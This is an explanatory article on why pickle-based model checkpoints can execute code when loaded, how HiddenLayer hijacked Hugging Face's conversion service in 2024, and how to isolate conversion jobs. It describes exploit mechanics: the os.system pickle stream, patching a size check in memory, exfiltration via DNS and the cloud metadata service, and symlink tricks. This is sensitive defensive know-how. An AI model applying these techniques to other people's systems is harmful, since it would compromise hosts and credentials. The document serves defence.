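# Safely converting untrusted serialized model files into tensor formats

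## Why loading a model file can run code

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, which developers save in a serialized model file so that another program can rebuild the model. Anyone can download these files from public sites. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than 1.8 million models, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Many of the files use pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle is a small program that runs when the file is loaded, so whoever wrote the file may be able to run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

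One remedy is to convert the file once, with safeguards in place, into a tensor format, which stores arrays of numbers and some descriptive data and has no instruction for running code. Later users load the converted copy instead of the original. However, someone still has to open the dangerous file to convert it.

### What a checkpoint holds

A model's numbers are stored in tensors, which are arrays with a name, a shape and an element type (dtype), such as 16-bit floating point. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, gathers a model's tensors in a state dict, a dictionary that maps parameter names to tensors. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) shows the state dict of a single normalization layer, which contains a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a batch counter. A large language model's state dict has far more entries of the same kind.

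A checkpoint is a serialized file that holds these weights and often other data. Training code may also save the optimizer's state so that an interrupted run can resume, along with step counters, settings, or the whole Python object that represents the model. Someone who only wants to run the model needs only the state dict. PyTorch recommends saving just the state dict for compatibility, but older files contain more and many libraries save more.

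Model files use pickle because they hold Python objects other than arrays of numbers. An array is easy to write to disk in any format, but an arbitrary Python object is not, and pickle does it without asking the developer to design anything. In the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, a user asked about reading PyTorch weights from Lua, the language of PyTorch's predecessor. The answer was that the Lua framework had its own serialization code, written from scratch, whereas PyTorch depends on pickle. Using pickle made saving robust and consistent with the rest of Python, but gave PyTorch less control over the format.

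### The pickle machine

Pickling an object produces a sequence of one-byte instructions called opcodes, some followed by arguments. To unpickle the object, Python runs the opcodes in a built-in interpreter called the pickle machine. Comments in Python's source code, in the copy that Android hosts, describe the machine in detail. It has a stack, where opcodes push and pop values, and a memo, a numbered store for objects to be reused. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object left on the stack.

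The same source file contains a harmless example. A class named `_Example` has one attribute, `value`. The example makes one instance with the value 42, puts it into a list twice, and pickles the list. Leaving out bookkeeping, the machine rebuilds it like this:

| Opcodes | What the machine does | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LIST | Pushes an empty list | `[]` |
| GLOBAL `copy_reg _reconstructor` | Imports a helper function from Python's library and pushes it | the function |
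| GLOBAL `pickletools _Example`, GLOBAL `__builtin__ object`, NONE | Imports two classes, pushes both, then pushes the value None | `None` |
| TUPLE | Packs those three values into one tuple | `(_Example, object, None)` |
| REDUCE | Pops the tuple and the function, calls the function with the tuple as its arguments, pushes the result | a blank `_Example` |
| PUT 5 | Copies the blank object into memo slot 5 | the same object |
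| DICT, UNICODE `value`, INT 42, SETITEM | Makes a dictionary with one entry | `{'value': 42}` |
| BUILD | Pops the dictionary and writes its entries into the object's attributes | `_Example` with value 42 |
| APPEND | Moves the object into the list | a list of one |
| GET 5, APPEND | Fetches the same object from the memo and adds it again | a list of two |
| STOP | Returns the list | empty |

GLOBAL reads the module and the name directly from the file, then imports the object they identify. A newer opcode, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same import but pops the two strings from the stack. If an object's class defines a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with the saved data, and that method can contain any code.

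The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but its REDUCE instruction can call ordinary Python functions to do that work. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that pickle stores functions and classes by name, so the loading computer must already have them installed. This prevents attackers from including their own functions, but it is a weak limit because Python's standard library already has functions that start other programs, as well as `exec`, which runs any text as Python code.

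The documentation gives a 35-byte example that runs a shell command. GLOBAL imports `system` from the `os` module, a function that passes a command to the operating system. The stream then pushes the string `echo hello world` and packs it in a tuple, and REDUCE makes the call. The same opcodes rebuilt `_Example`, with a different name in the GLOBAL. A developer can also produce such a stream without writing opcodes by hand, by defining a `__reduce__` method on a Python class. The method returns a callable (a function or class that can be invoked) and its arguments. Pickle calls the method when it saves the object and records what it returned. When the file is loaded, the machine makes the recorded call.

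A model file can run malicious code when loaded and still work normally, so the victim may not notice. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* uses a tool named fickling to insert a call to `exec` at the start of an existing pickle. The call runs first and leaves its empty return value on the stack. The original opcodes then run as usual, and STOP returns the object on top of the stack, so the program receives exactly the data it expected. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model file altered in this way, with a command at the front that deletes the user's files.

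Before version 2.3, Python's unpickler called a function only if its author had marked it as safe for unpickling. According to comments in the source code, version 2.3 dropped this check because nobody had done an adequate security analysis to support it, and no use of pickle seemed to justify doing one. Public model hubs, which appeared much later, would have justified it. Python's developers now advise users in the documentation to unpickle only data they trust.

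Banning the opcodes would not help, because benign files depend on them. An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint uses GLOBAL and REDUCE to call the function that reassembles each tensor. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive opcodes into those that import, those that invoke, and those that alter an existing object, and all three kinds appear in benign models. A malicious file differs from a benign one in which callables it names and what it does with them.

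### The PyTorch archive

A modern PyTorch file is not a bare pickle. Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive:

```
checkpoint.pth
  data.pkl     the pickle stream
  byteorder    "little" or "big" (since PyTorch 2.1)
  data/0       raw bytes of the first storage
  data/1       raw bytes of the second storage, and so on
  version      number of the archive format
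```

A storage is a flat array of numbers in memory, and a tensor is a view of a storage. The pickle stream describes each tensor by its shape, its starting position and the steps between its elements. It identifies the storage by a persistent ID, which pickle uses to refer to data outside the stream. The opcode BINPERSID passes that ID to a method of the loading program, and PyTorch's method fetches the matching file from `data/`. Nearly all of a checkpoint's bytes are therefore plain numbers, and the danger is in `data.pkl`, which is usually a very small part of the checkpoint.

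Several tensors can share a storage, so a converter has to decide whether to keep the sharing or write separate copies. In PyTorch's example, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and another is a view of the even ones. The file contains a single storage, and doubling the evens after loading also changes the first tensor. A storage can also be much larger than the tensor that uses it. When PyTorch saves a five-element slice of a 999-element tensor, all 999 values go into the file, and a converter that copied the whole storage would include 994 values that aren't in the slice. The file may also lack `data/`, because for some hardware, such as Google's XLA devices, PyTorch instead pickles the tensors as arrays from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays.

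### Other formats

Pickle also turns up inside formats that go by other names, and some formats without any pickle can still do more than deliver numbers.

| Format | What the file holds | What loading it can do |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, dill, joblib | A pickle stream, or a close variant | Call any function installed on the computer |
| PyTorch (`torch.save`) | ZIP archive with a pickle stream and storages | The same, unless the loader restricts the callables |
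| NeMo checkpoint | TAR archive around a pickle-based checkpoint | The same |
| NumPy `.npy`, `.npz` | Numeric arrays, or arrays of Python objects | Nothing for numeric arrays; object arrays contain pickle and can run code |
| Keras HDF5 (`.h5`) | Weights, and often the model's layers | Run code stored with a layer; HDF5 can also link to other files |
| TorchScript (`torch.jit.save`) | ZIP archive with pickles, tensors and a folder of model code | Load code that came with the file |
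| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Set up a graph whose operations can include reading and writing files |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of operations | Read tensor data from other files that the model names by path |
| GGUF | Weights, metadata, usually a chat template | Read data only; other software runs the template later |
| safetensors | A length field, a JSON header and raw tensor bytes | Read data only |

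The sources differ on which formats can run code. Casey and colleagues list NumPy, HDF5 and ONNX next to pickle as formats through which an attacker can inject code, but this list is too coarse for judging a particular file. Most NumPy files hold only numbers, and Qin and colleagues identified these by opening each file in NumPy's restricted mode, which fails if the file needs pickle. ONNX uses Protocol Buffers, an encoding that Qin and colleagues class as data, so the risk lies in what the loading program does with the contents. Kellas and colleagues say that ONNX and SavedModel both permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, but know of no real attack that did so. TorchScript archives contain code as well as data. Debian's archived copy of PyTorch's design notes, *serialization.md*, shows a `code/` folder of readable `.py` files next to the pickles and the tensor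 data.

### What the attacker controls, and what conversion has to protect

It is safest to assume that an attacker chose every byte of an untrusted file, including the opcodes, the archive around them, the declared sizes and shapes, the tensor names and values, and anything appended at the end (Python's unpickler ignores bytes after STOP). The defender wants usable tensors without giving the file power over the host (the computer that does the conversion), the credentials reachable from it (such as access tokens and keys), or the output, which other people will load and trust.

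Real attackers have targeted the first two. Researchers cited by Kellas and colleagues have found pickles on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials, or opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Control over the output is easier to overlook. Code that runs inside a converter can change the weights just before the converter writes them. The resulting safetensors file is valid, so format checks will not detect the change.

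Kellas and colleagues use a narrower threat model, which suits their aim of building a loader that limits what a pickle may call. Their attacker wants to run Python code, either during loading or afterwards through a method that the pickle has overwritten. They exclude tampering with the weights and attacks that only crash the loading program or exhaust its resources. A conversion service cannot ignore crashes and resource exhaustion, because one hostile file could stop the work for everybody else. But if an attacker trained a hidden behaviour into the model before upload, a correct conversion preserves it.

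Conversion, then, means reading the state dict out of a serialized model file and writing the same named tensors into a tensor format, while discarding every other object in the source. The work divides into four roles:

- The fetcher downloads the file and records its digest, a short fingerprint of the bytes that changes if any of them change.
- The converter opens the file, in isolation from everything worth stealing.
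- The verifier checks the output.
- The publisher releases it.

If one script does all four jobs, code in a malicious file runs in the same process that holds the upload token. Separating the jobs means that only the converter interprets the file, and the converter needs no network connection or secrets.

### How common the files are

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats in use on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, each time counting repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, from March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files. Many of these also offered a safetensors version. Repositories with both formats were downloaded 1.7 billion times a month. Those with only pickle were still downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

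Qin and colleagues, whose paper introduces a new pickle scanner, found a much lower share. Of the 10,023 repositories they examined with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The 45% and 9% figures cover different sets of repositories, so the difference between them doesn't measure a decline over time. The March 2025 figure of 45% covers all popular repositories, whatever their age, while the later figure covers only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. A model from 2021 that people still download therefore counts only in the first figure, and old formats are probably more common among older models.

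The studies also counted differently, though this probably explains little of the gap. Kellas and colleagues judged the format by the file extension. Qin and colleagues also started with extensions, which gave them 10,125 suspect files. They accepted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had already returned a result for them, and tested nearly all of the remaining 1,266, loading the PyTorch files in an isolated container. Of those, 580 turned out not to need pickle. Extensions alone would therefore have overcounted by about 6% of the suspect files, far too little to explain the difference between 9% and 45%. Establishing a real trend would require measuring the same kind of repository twice. The later figure does show that people still publish new models as pickle, years after safetensors came out, and that some of them become very popular.

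### Why developers convert, or do not

Casey and colleagues studied how the owners of older models responded to safetensors. Using data from August 2024, they selected 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that existed before the format's release in September 2022 and were still being changed in 2024. They also collected the pull requests (proposed changes that a repository's owner can accept or ignore) that Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool had opened across 35,094 repositories.

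Owners had merged 13.9% of the tool's pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. The merged share rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Casey and colleagues read the open requests as a sign that developers distrust the tool or do not want it, but neglect would also leave requests open. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public repository, so many owners received requests they hadn't asked for, and some may have stopped checking their repositories. There is little evidence of owners' reasons, since only 27 of the pull requests had two or more comments from human developers.

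In those 27, developers mainly worried about whether the converted file worked properly. They reported files that crashed on loading, conversions that produced the wrong set of files, and models that performed worse after conversion. In one case the output seemed to come from the original model rather than the fine-tuned one. Casey and colleagues did not reproduce these failures, so the cause could lie in the tool, the format or the developers' own code. One known difficulty is tied weights, where two parts of a model use the same tensor, because PyTorch and safetensors handle shared storages differently.

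Hugging Face's staff argued for safetensors by citing what a pickle lets an attacker do, while one developer who also wanted the format replied that the point was mostly faster loading. In one pull request, developers discussed turning off safe serialization because the model could not support safetensors.

Owners of older repositories that adopted safetensors rarely converted the files themselves. Casey and colleagues found 418 commits that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of them merged a pull request from Hugging Face's tool. The original PyTorch file stayed in place in 98.7% of the repositories. Programs that request that file by name, and older programs that support only its format, will still load it.

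## The hijacking of Hugging Face's conversion service in 2024

Hugging Face's conversion tool, which produced nearly all of those safetensors files, used to load pickle files without restriction. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a model submitted for conversion could run its own code inside the tool. Auditors had reported the underlying fault nine months earlier.

The tool is a web page on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service for small applications. A visitor enters the name of a repository, and a script called `convert.py` downloads the PyTorch file, converts it and opens a pull request with the safetensors copy. Casey and colleagues report that the pull request came from the visitor's own account until March 2023. Since then it has come from a shared account, SFconvertbot, so the tool has needed an access token for that account.

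### The audit finding

In March 2023 the research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings. The eighth, TOB-SFTN-8, concerned the conversion script `convert.py`, which called `torch.load`, PyTorch's function for opening checkpoints, without setting `weights_only=True`, an option that limits which callables a pickle can use. An attacker could therefore upload a malicious model and have its code run on Hugging Face's systems during conversion.

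The auditors rated the attack as easy but left its severity "undetermined", because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own site or what protected it there. Hugging Face received the report and could have told them. The tool was already in heavy use. Casey and colleagues collected a public log of conversions from before April 2023, which lists 8,333 pull requests.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that Hugging Face add a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either set `weights_only` or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning with a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

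The prompt appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line, because the web page called the conversion code directly. Pressing Enter counted as consent, and the flag `-y` skipped the question. The security company Checkmarx points out that an attacker could hide this flag among other settings in a model's installation instructions. A copy of the hosted script from about August 2023 shows that Hugging Face used the prompt to advise people who did not trust a file to use the hosted service instead. This protected their own computers but directed the most suspicious files to a shared machine that loaded them without restriction.

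### What HiddenLayer did on the live service

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes an attack that required only a model file. The researchers first ran the converter on their own computer. They added code to AlexNet, a well-known image model, that printed a word when the model loaded. The word appeared, so the model's code was running in the converter's process, but the conversion then failed a file-size check.

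HiddenLayer describes this check as rejecting any difference in size of more than 1% between source and output. The August 2023 and March 2026 copies of the script reject an output only if it is more than 1% larger than the source. The altered source was therefore probably smaller than its converted copy, perhaps because the researchers' tool had compressed the archive. Either version of the check is weak against tampering, because a model's weights can be changed without changing the file's size.

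The script loaded the model before checking the file sizes, and Python programs can replace their own functions while running, so the model's code could alter the size check before it ran. HiddenLayer's next version of the model replaced the check with an unrelated library function that accepted the same two file names and raised no error. The conversion then succeeded locally. When the researchers submitted the model to Hugging Face's service, SFconvertbot opened a pull request as usual.

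The script also reloaded the safetensors file and compared each tensor with the copy in memory. This catches errors in writing the file but not changes that an attacker's code makes in memory beforehand. For models built with Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, the August 2023 version also compared the outputs of two loaded models, which the code labelled as the PyTorch and safetensors versions. It loaded both from the same folder with identical instructions, so the test couldn't detect a difference between the original and the conversion.

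The researchers then looked for the bot's token. The script loaded models and opened pull requests in the same container (an isolated environment for running a program), so the token had to be accessible there. They found in the code that it was stored in an environment variable, a setting that any code in the process can read. To test whether an attacker could send the token elsewhere, they submitted a model that made a web request to their own server, and the request arrived.

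HiddenLayer stopped there and says it did not take the token. That the token could have been stolen is therefore an inference, though a strong one, because the researchers had already run code in the process and contacted an outside server from it, and they had only to read the variable. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) calls the hijacking "hypothetically possible", which is accurate for the theft but understates what HiddenLayer had already done, which was to run its code on the live service.

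### What HiddenLayer tested elsewhere

An attacker who could change the converter once might also affect every later user. HiddenLayer tested this in its own Space, not on Hugging Face's converter. The researchers built a small application with Gradio, the web-interface library that the real service used. It ran whatever code a visitor entered and then printed a greeting. They replaced the greeting function, refreshed the page, and still got the altered greeting, because the program had kept running between visits.

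HiddenLayer concluded from this that an attacker could replace the function that writes safetensors files, so that each later conversion would contain weights the attacker chose. It also concluded that the attacker could capture the personal tokens users entered to convert private repositories, and use them to access those users' other private models and datasets. Both conclusions are plausible for a service built in the same way. However, HiddenLayer did not test whether Hugging Face's converter restarted between jobs, so its claim to have "proved" that an attacker could interfere with any conversion is too strong.

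### How far a forged pull request could spread

HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot. Google and Microsoft, which together hosted 905 models on the site, had accepted its changes in some of their repositories. HiddenLayer checked the ten most downloaded models from each company. Those with a merged pull request from the bot had been downloaded 16.3 million times in the previous month. One Google image model accounted for 3.8 million of those downloads. Its owners had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected another that changed only the README. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and reported no real attack.

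A repository owner would have struggled to spot a forged conversion because weights are not readable text, so an ordinary comparison of two versions reveals nothing useful. An owner could use a program to compare the original and the conversion tensor by tensor, but HiddenLayer thought most accepted the bot's changes on trust. That is only partly right, since Casey and colleagues found that owners left most of the bot's pull requests open.

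An open pull request could still reach users, because around the end of 2023 Hugging Face changed Transformers to use such requests automatically. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* shows the commit. If a program requests safetensors weights and the repository has none, the library looks for an open pull request that contains them and loads the model from there. If it finds none, it has the Space convert the model, waits for the pull request, and loads from that. For public models the library accepts only pull requests from SFconvertbot, which keeps out forgeries by ordinary users but not by anyone holding the bot's token.

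HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the case, and its 2024 press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, ends by promoting its platform for protecting models. The release also describes the exposure as affecting everyone whose models the service had converted, which is true of the risk but not of any known damage.

### Hugging Face's response

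HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. Hugging Face does not appear to have responded publicly. The Hacker News quotes no reply, and the mid-2024 threads listed on the Space's discussion page are about issues such as failed conversions and missing weights.

Hugging Face probably adopted the auditors' long-term recommendation between February and June 2024, about a year after they made it. A user's duplicate of the Space, hosted on Hugging Face and dating from June 2024 or earlier, already sets `weights_only=True`. It is unclear whether Hugging Face also replaced the bot's token or reviewed earlier pull requests. The bot kept operating, and an unlabelled counter on a later copy of its Hugging Face profile reads 51,307, about 8,650 more than HiddenLayer's figure if both count the same thing.

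Hugging Face had related problems elsewhere on its platform. Researchers at the security company Wiz used pickle to run code in Hugging Face's sandboxed computing environments, and Hugging Face says it has fixed the flaws involved. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company later detected unauthorized access to Spaces secrets, the credentials that applications on Spaces store, and BTW Media's *hugging face spaces secrets token rotation accountability* dates the disclosure to 31 May 2024. Hugging Face revoked some of the exposed tokens and advised users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which have narrower permissions. No known evidence connects either incident to SFconvertbot.

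### The service in 2026

The Space was still running in March 2026, and the file history at Hugging Face shows that its staff had updated `convert.py` about two months earlier. The version that Hugging Face hosted then works as follows:

1. The script lists the repository's files. Unless someone forces a new conversion, it stops if a safetensors file already exists or if SFconvertbot has already opened a pull request for the same version.
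2. It downloads the PyTorch weights, along with a configuration file that helps it identify tied weights.
3. It loads the weights with `weights_only=True` and takes out the state dict.
4. Where several names refer to the same tensor data, it keeps one and records the others in the output's metadata.
5. It writes the safetensors file, checks its size, reloads it and compares the tensors.
6. It opens the pull request and deletes its temporary folder.

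All six steps still run in one process, which holds the token throughout. The restricted load blocks HiddenLayer's method, but if an attacker found a way around it, the model's code would again run in the same process that performs the checks and holds the token. Hugging Face may now limit the container's outgoing connections or restart it between jobs, but neither change would be visible in the script.

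A converter can also run an attacker's code without using pickle. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a different script, which converts checkpoints of a speech model. The script executes a supplied string as Python code without properly validating it, so an attacker can take over the computer of anyone who converts a malicious checkpoint. Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates reports of security flaws, submitted this one through a bug bounty programme in October 2025. The vendor rejected it in November, and the advisory came out in December. Restricting the pickle loader would not fix this kind of flaw, because the conversion script runs the string directly.

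### Properties that would have stopped the attack

HiddenLayer, which sells model scanning, mainly recommends scanning models before doing anything else with them. Its other recommendation, which does not depend on a product, is to avoid running untrusted code in the same application that provides an important public service, even inside a sandbox. Separating the converter from the token and the checks limits the damage from a malicious file that a scanner fails to recognise.

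The verifier also needs to read the tensors from the source file itself, without running the pickle's code. If it compares the output only with tensors that the converter supplies, a compromised converter can alter both.

| Failure | Where HiddenLayer showed it | Property that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code ran in the converter's process | Live service | The converter calls no function that the file names, or only functions on a short, reviewed list |
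| The model's code replaced the size check | Local copy, then live service | A separate verifier checks the output, in a process that the model's code cannot reach |
| The bot's token was within reach, and the container could contact outside servers | Live service for the outside connection; the researchers located the token in the code but did not take it | The converter holds no credentials and has no network access; the fetcher downloads the source and the publisher alone holds the upload token |
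| Changes to the running program persisted for later visitors | HiddenLayer's own Space only | Each conversion starts in a fresh environment, and the service destroys that environment afterwards |

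## How to isolate a conversion job

Splitting Hugging Face's single-process script into separate processes helps only if each process loses the permissions it doesn't need. For example, running the converter in its own container doesn't protect the token if the converter can still read it from a shared folder.

The design below assumes that a malicious file will take over the converter. A careful loader makes this much less likely, but loaders have bugs, so the isolation has to work even when the loader fails.

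### What each role may touch

| Role | Network access | Credentials | What it does with the file | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The source site only | At most a read-only download token | Copies the bytes to disk and computes a digest | The download token, and a chance to substitute another source file |
| Converter | None | None | Parses the source and writes one output file | Control over that output file |
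| Verifier | None | None | Parses the output | A chance to approve a bad file |
| Publisher | The release site only | The release token | Uploads the exact bytes that the verifier approved | The power to release anything |

The fetcher has to be a plain downloader. Many model libraries download and load a model in a single call, so a fetcher built on one of them may load the file it was only supposed to store. Unpacking or scanning the archive also involves parsing it, so those steps belong in a container without network access. The fetcher requests one exact revision, stops at a size limit and saves the file under a name the operator chose.

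The publisher receives a file and the digest that the verifier approved, recomputes the file's digest, and uploads the file if the digests match. It doesn't parse the model either. It should run on a different machine from the converter, because an attacker who breaks out of a container can reach whatever else is on that machine.

To catch altered weights, the service has to compare the output with the source. A second isolated job reads the source with a different program that does not execute the pickle, and lists the tensor names, shapes and digests. The verifier compares the output with that list without opening the source file, so a bug in the second job's pickle reader doesn't put the attacker's code inside the verifier. To change the weights undetected, an attacker has to make both programs produce matching wrong results.

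### The UK government's pattern for importing data

Governments have a similar problem when they bring documents from the internet into a protected network. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed it with a pattern for safely importing data. The sending side converts the complex file into a simple format and passes the result across a one-way link. The receiving side then verifies the result before any application uses it.

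*Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from Everfox, which sells such equipment, describes one device that works this way. A server on the untrusted side extracts the useful information from a document and writes it into a simple data structure. A separate circuit board checks that structure in hardware logic, which has no software to exploit. A second server, on the trusted side, builds a new document from the data that passed. The device drops anything it cannot parse as an expected file type.

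The steps correspond closely to the roles in a conversion:

| NCSC step or principle | Counterpart in a conversion |
|---|---|
| End the outside network connection and carry over only its contents | The fetcher hands over a file; the converter never has a connection to the source site |
| Transform complex data into a simple, verifiable type | The converter turns a pickle archive into safetensors |
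| Pass data one way | The converter writes to an output directory and receives nothing back |
| Verify the simple data | The verifier checks the safetensors file |
| Keep complex data handling separate | Only the converter and the second reading job parse the source, each in its own container |
| Reset to a known good state after processing | The service destroys the converter after one file |

The one-way step is weaker in a conversion service, which uses an ordinary directory instead of a data diode, a device that carries data in one direction only. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists data diodes among the common components of government systems. The service comes close to a diode's effect by stopping the converter before anything reads its output, so the converter cannot react to what the verifier does.

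Transformation also suits model files because, unlike scanning, it does not need to recognise malicious content. Everfox's extraction software, for example, copies out the information it understands and leaves the rest behind. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, another vendor's brochure, argues that antivirus programs and sandboxes miss new attacks because they depend on detection. Both companies sell the alternative to detection, but the argument is sound for pickles because a converter that keeps only tensors discards a malicious callable whether or not a scanner has a rule for it.

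Checking the structure of a converted file protects the computer that loads it, but doesn't establish that the weights match those in the source file. Confirming that requires comparing the two sets of weights.

The NCSC is now retiring the pattern. In April 2026 it announced new guidance on moving data between systems with different levels of trust (NCSC, 2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import and export designs. The new guidance still describes a pipeline of functions, each of which adds confidence in the data, so the division of roles remains. It is meant for organisations that expect targeted attacks from people able to find or obtain unknown flaws (NCSC, *Cross domain approach and architecture*, 2026). That may well include a public service whose output thousands of other people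 load, but rarely someone converting one model for personal use.

### A container command for the converter

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system's kernel restricts. The kernel is the central program that controls memory, files and devices, and processes ask it for these through system calls. Docker is the most familiar tool for running containers. The following script starts a converter with Docker, waits up to 30 minutes, saves the log and removes the container:

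```bash
IMAGE="convert@sha256:..."       # the operator's own image, fixed by its digest
JOB=/jobs/0417

options=(
  --name convert-0417
  --pull never                   # use only an image already on this machine
  --network none                 # loopback only: no outside connections
  --read-only                    # the program's own files cannot change
  --mount "type=bind,src=$JOB/in/model.bin,dst=/in/model.bin,readonly"
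  --mount "type=bind,src=$JOB/out,dst=/out"    # a small, separate filesystem
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=64m # scratch space in memory
  --user 10001:10001             # an account without root's powers
  --cap-drop ALL                 # give up every special kernel permission
  --security-opt no-new-privileges   # and no way to regain them
  --memory 24g --memory-swap 24g # equal values mean no swap space
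  --cpus 4
  --pids-limit 128               # at most 128 processes and threads
  --log-driver json-file --log-opt max-size=1m
)

docker run --detach "${options[@]}" "$IMAGE" \
  /in/model.bin /out/model.safetensors
timeout 30m docker wait convert-0417 || docker kill convert-0417
docker logs convert-0417 > "$JOB/convert.log" 2>&1
docker rm --force convert-0417
```

The memory, time and process limits are examples, and a large checkpoint may need higher ones. Docker's options change between versions, so an operator should check the script against the documentation for the installed version and then test it. For the test, the operator can replace the converter with a harmless program and confirm that it fails when it tries to look up a host name, overwrite the source file, start 200 processes or fill the host's disk.

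**Network.** If the conversion job has no outside network interface, malicious code cannot open a reverse shell, download more code or send data to its author. HiddenLayer's test request from the conversion service would have failed. Blocking only web traffic is not enough, because a program can still leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into addresses. The program puts the data into a host name under a domain that the attacker controls, and the lookup carries it to the attacker's server. Most cloud providers also run a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which can issue temporary credentials to any process on the machine that requests them. A firewall rule that blocks internet traffic may leave that address open.

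A container without network access can still communicate through files mounted inside it. The most dangerous of these is Docker's control socket, which some guides recommend mounting. A program that can write to the socket can start a new container with full access to the host, so the socket must not be mounted in the converter's container.

Mounting the source file read-only prevents the converter from replacing it after the fetcher has recorded its digest. The script mounts only that file because mounting the whole download folder could expose other people's private models. The `--read-only` option protects the converter's program on disk but not in memory, where HiddenLayer's model replaced the size check.

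Docker does not limit how much a container can write to an ordinary mounted directory, so one hostile model could fill the host's disk and stop every other job. To prevent this, the operator creates a filesystem on the host for each job, with a fixed capacity somewhat larger than the expected output, and mounts it at the job's `out` path. This also limits how many files the converter can create.

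**Privileges.** Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into capabilities, such as permission to mount filesystems or ignore file ownership. A converter needs none of them. The `no-new-privileges` setting prevents it from regaining powers through installed programs that normally run as root. The script also leaves on Docker's default system-call filter, which blocks calls that few programs need. A custom filter could be much stricter. These restrictions reduce the number of kernel functions an attacker can reach, but the converter must still read files, allocate memory and start threads, so an attacker could still exploit a kernel flaw in any of those functions.

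A pickle can declare an enormous array or build a structure that expands as it loads. The memory limit stops such a job before it exhausts the host's memory. The `--cpus` option limits how fast the converter uses processor time but not how long it runs, so it won't stop a file that keeps the converter busy forever. The script therefore stops the container from outside after 30 minutes. An attacker can still tie up the converter for the full half hour with each submission, so a public service also needs to limit how many files each person may submit.

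Removing the container after each job discards every process and temporary file in it, so a change to the running converter cannot affect the next user. Everfox similarly starts a separate process for each item. But `docker rm` does not repair the host. Malicious code that escaped the container may still be on the host when the next job starts, so a service that takes files from strangers has reason to replace the whole virtual machine regularly.

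### Opening what the converter leaves behind

An attacker may have controlled the converter when it wrote its output, so the output directory may contain something other than a safetensors file. For example, `/out/model.safetensors` could be a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path. That path might not exist inside the container, but on the host it could lead to a private key. A verifier that runs on the host and doesn't check for links would read the key, and an error message could then expose part of it in a public log.

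Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* describes the same mistake in NVIDIA's container software, where a specially made image could exploit the way a setup program followed links. The flaw scored 8.5 out of 10 for severity.

Other objects cause smaller problems. A program that opens a named pipe can wait forever for data. A sparse file can have a listed size of a terabyte while using almost no disk space, then fill another disk if the copy writes out its empty regions. File names can contain line breaks, or begin with a dash so that a command-line tool treats them as options.

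The host can avoid most of this with a short procedure:

1. Wait until Docker has removed the container, so that nothing can change the directory during the checks.
2. Open only the expected name. On Linux, the flag `O_NOFOLLOW` refuses a symbolic link in the last part of the path, and `O_NONBLOCK` prevents a named pipe from holding up the program.
3. Examine the open file, not its name. It must be a regular file with a single hard link and a size below the limit.
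4. Copy the bytes from the open file into a new location that the converter never had access to, counting them against the limit and computing a digest.
5. Give the verifier only this copy, in its own container with no network.
6. Count the other entries in the output directory without opening them. An honest converter leaves none, so any extra entry sends the job to quarantine.

The new copy matters because somebody could change a file in the shared directory after the verifier checks it and before the publisher opens it. The digest ties the verifier's decision to the bytes that the publisher uploads.

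The verifier can be strict because its input format is simple. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus's guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends simple formats and strict validation before any application processes the data. New Zealand's intelligence agency GCSB requires classified systems to validate all data passing through a content filter and block whatever fails. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends quarantining data that fails its checks until someone has reviewed it. A conversion service can likewise hold a failed output instead of trying to repair it, since a repair tool would be another program parsing hostile input.

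The log and the exit code should also be treated as untrusted, because malicious code can print "verification passed" and exit with the code for success. It can also print control sequences that hide or rewrite lines on an administrator's screen. The script caps the size of the log, but a person should still read it in a viewer that displays control characters as plain text. No later step should base a decision on the log's contents. A failed job may also print part of a private model's contents, so the log should not be public by default.

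### Recent escapes from containers

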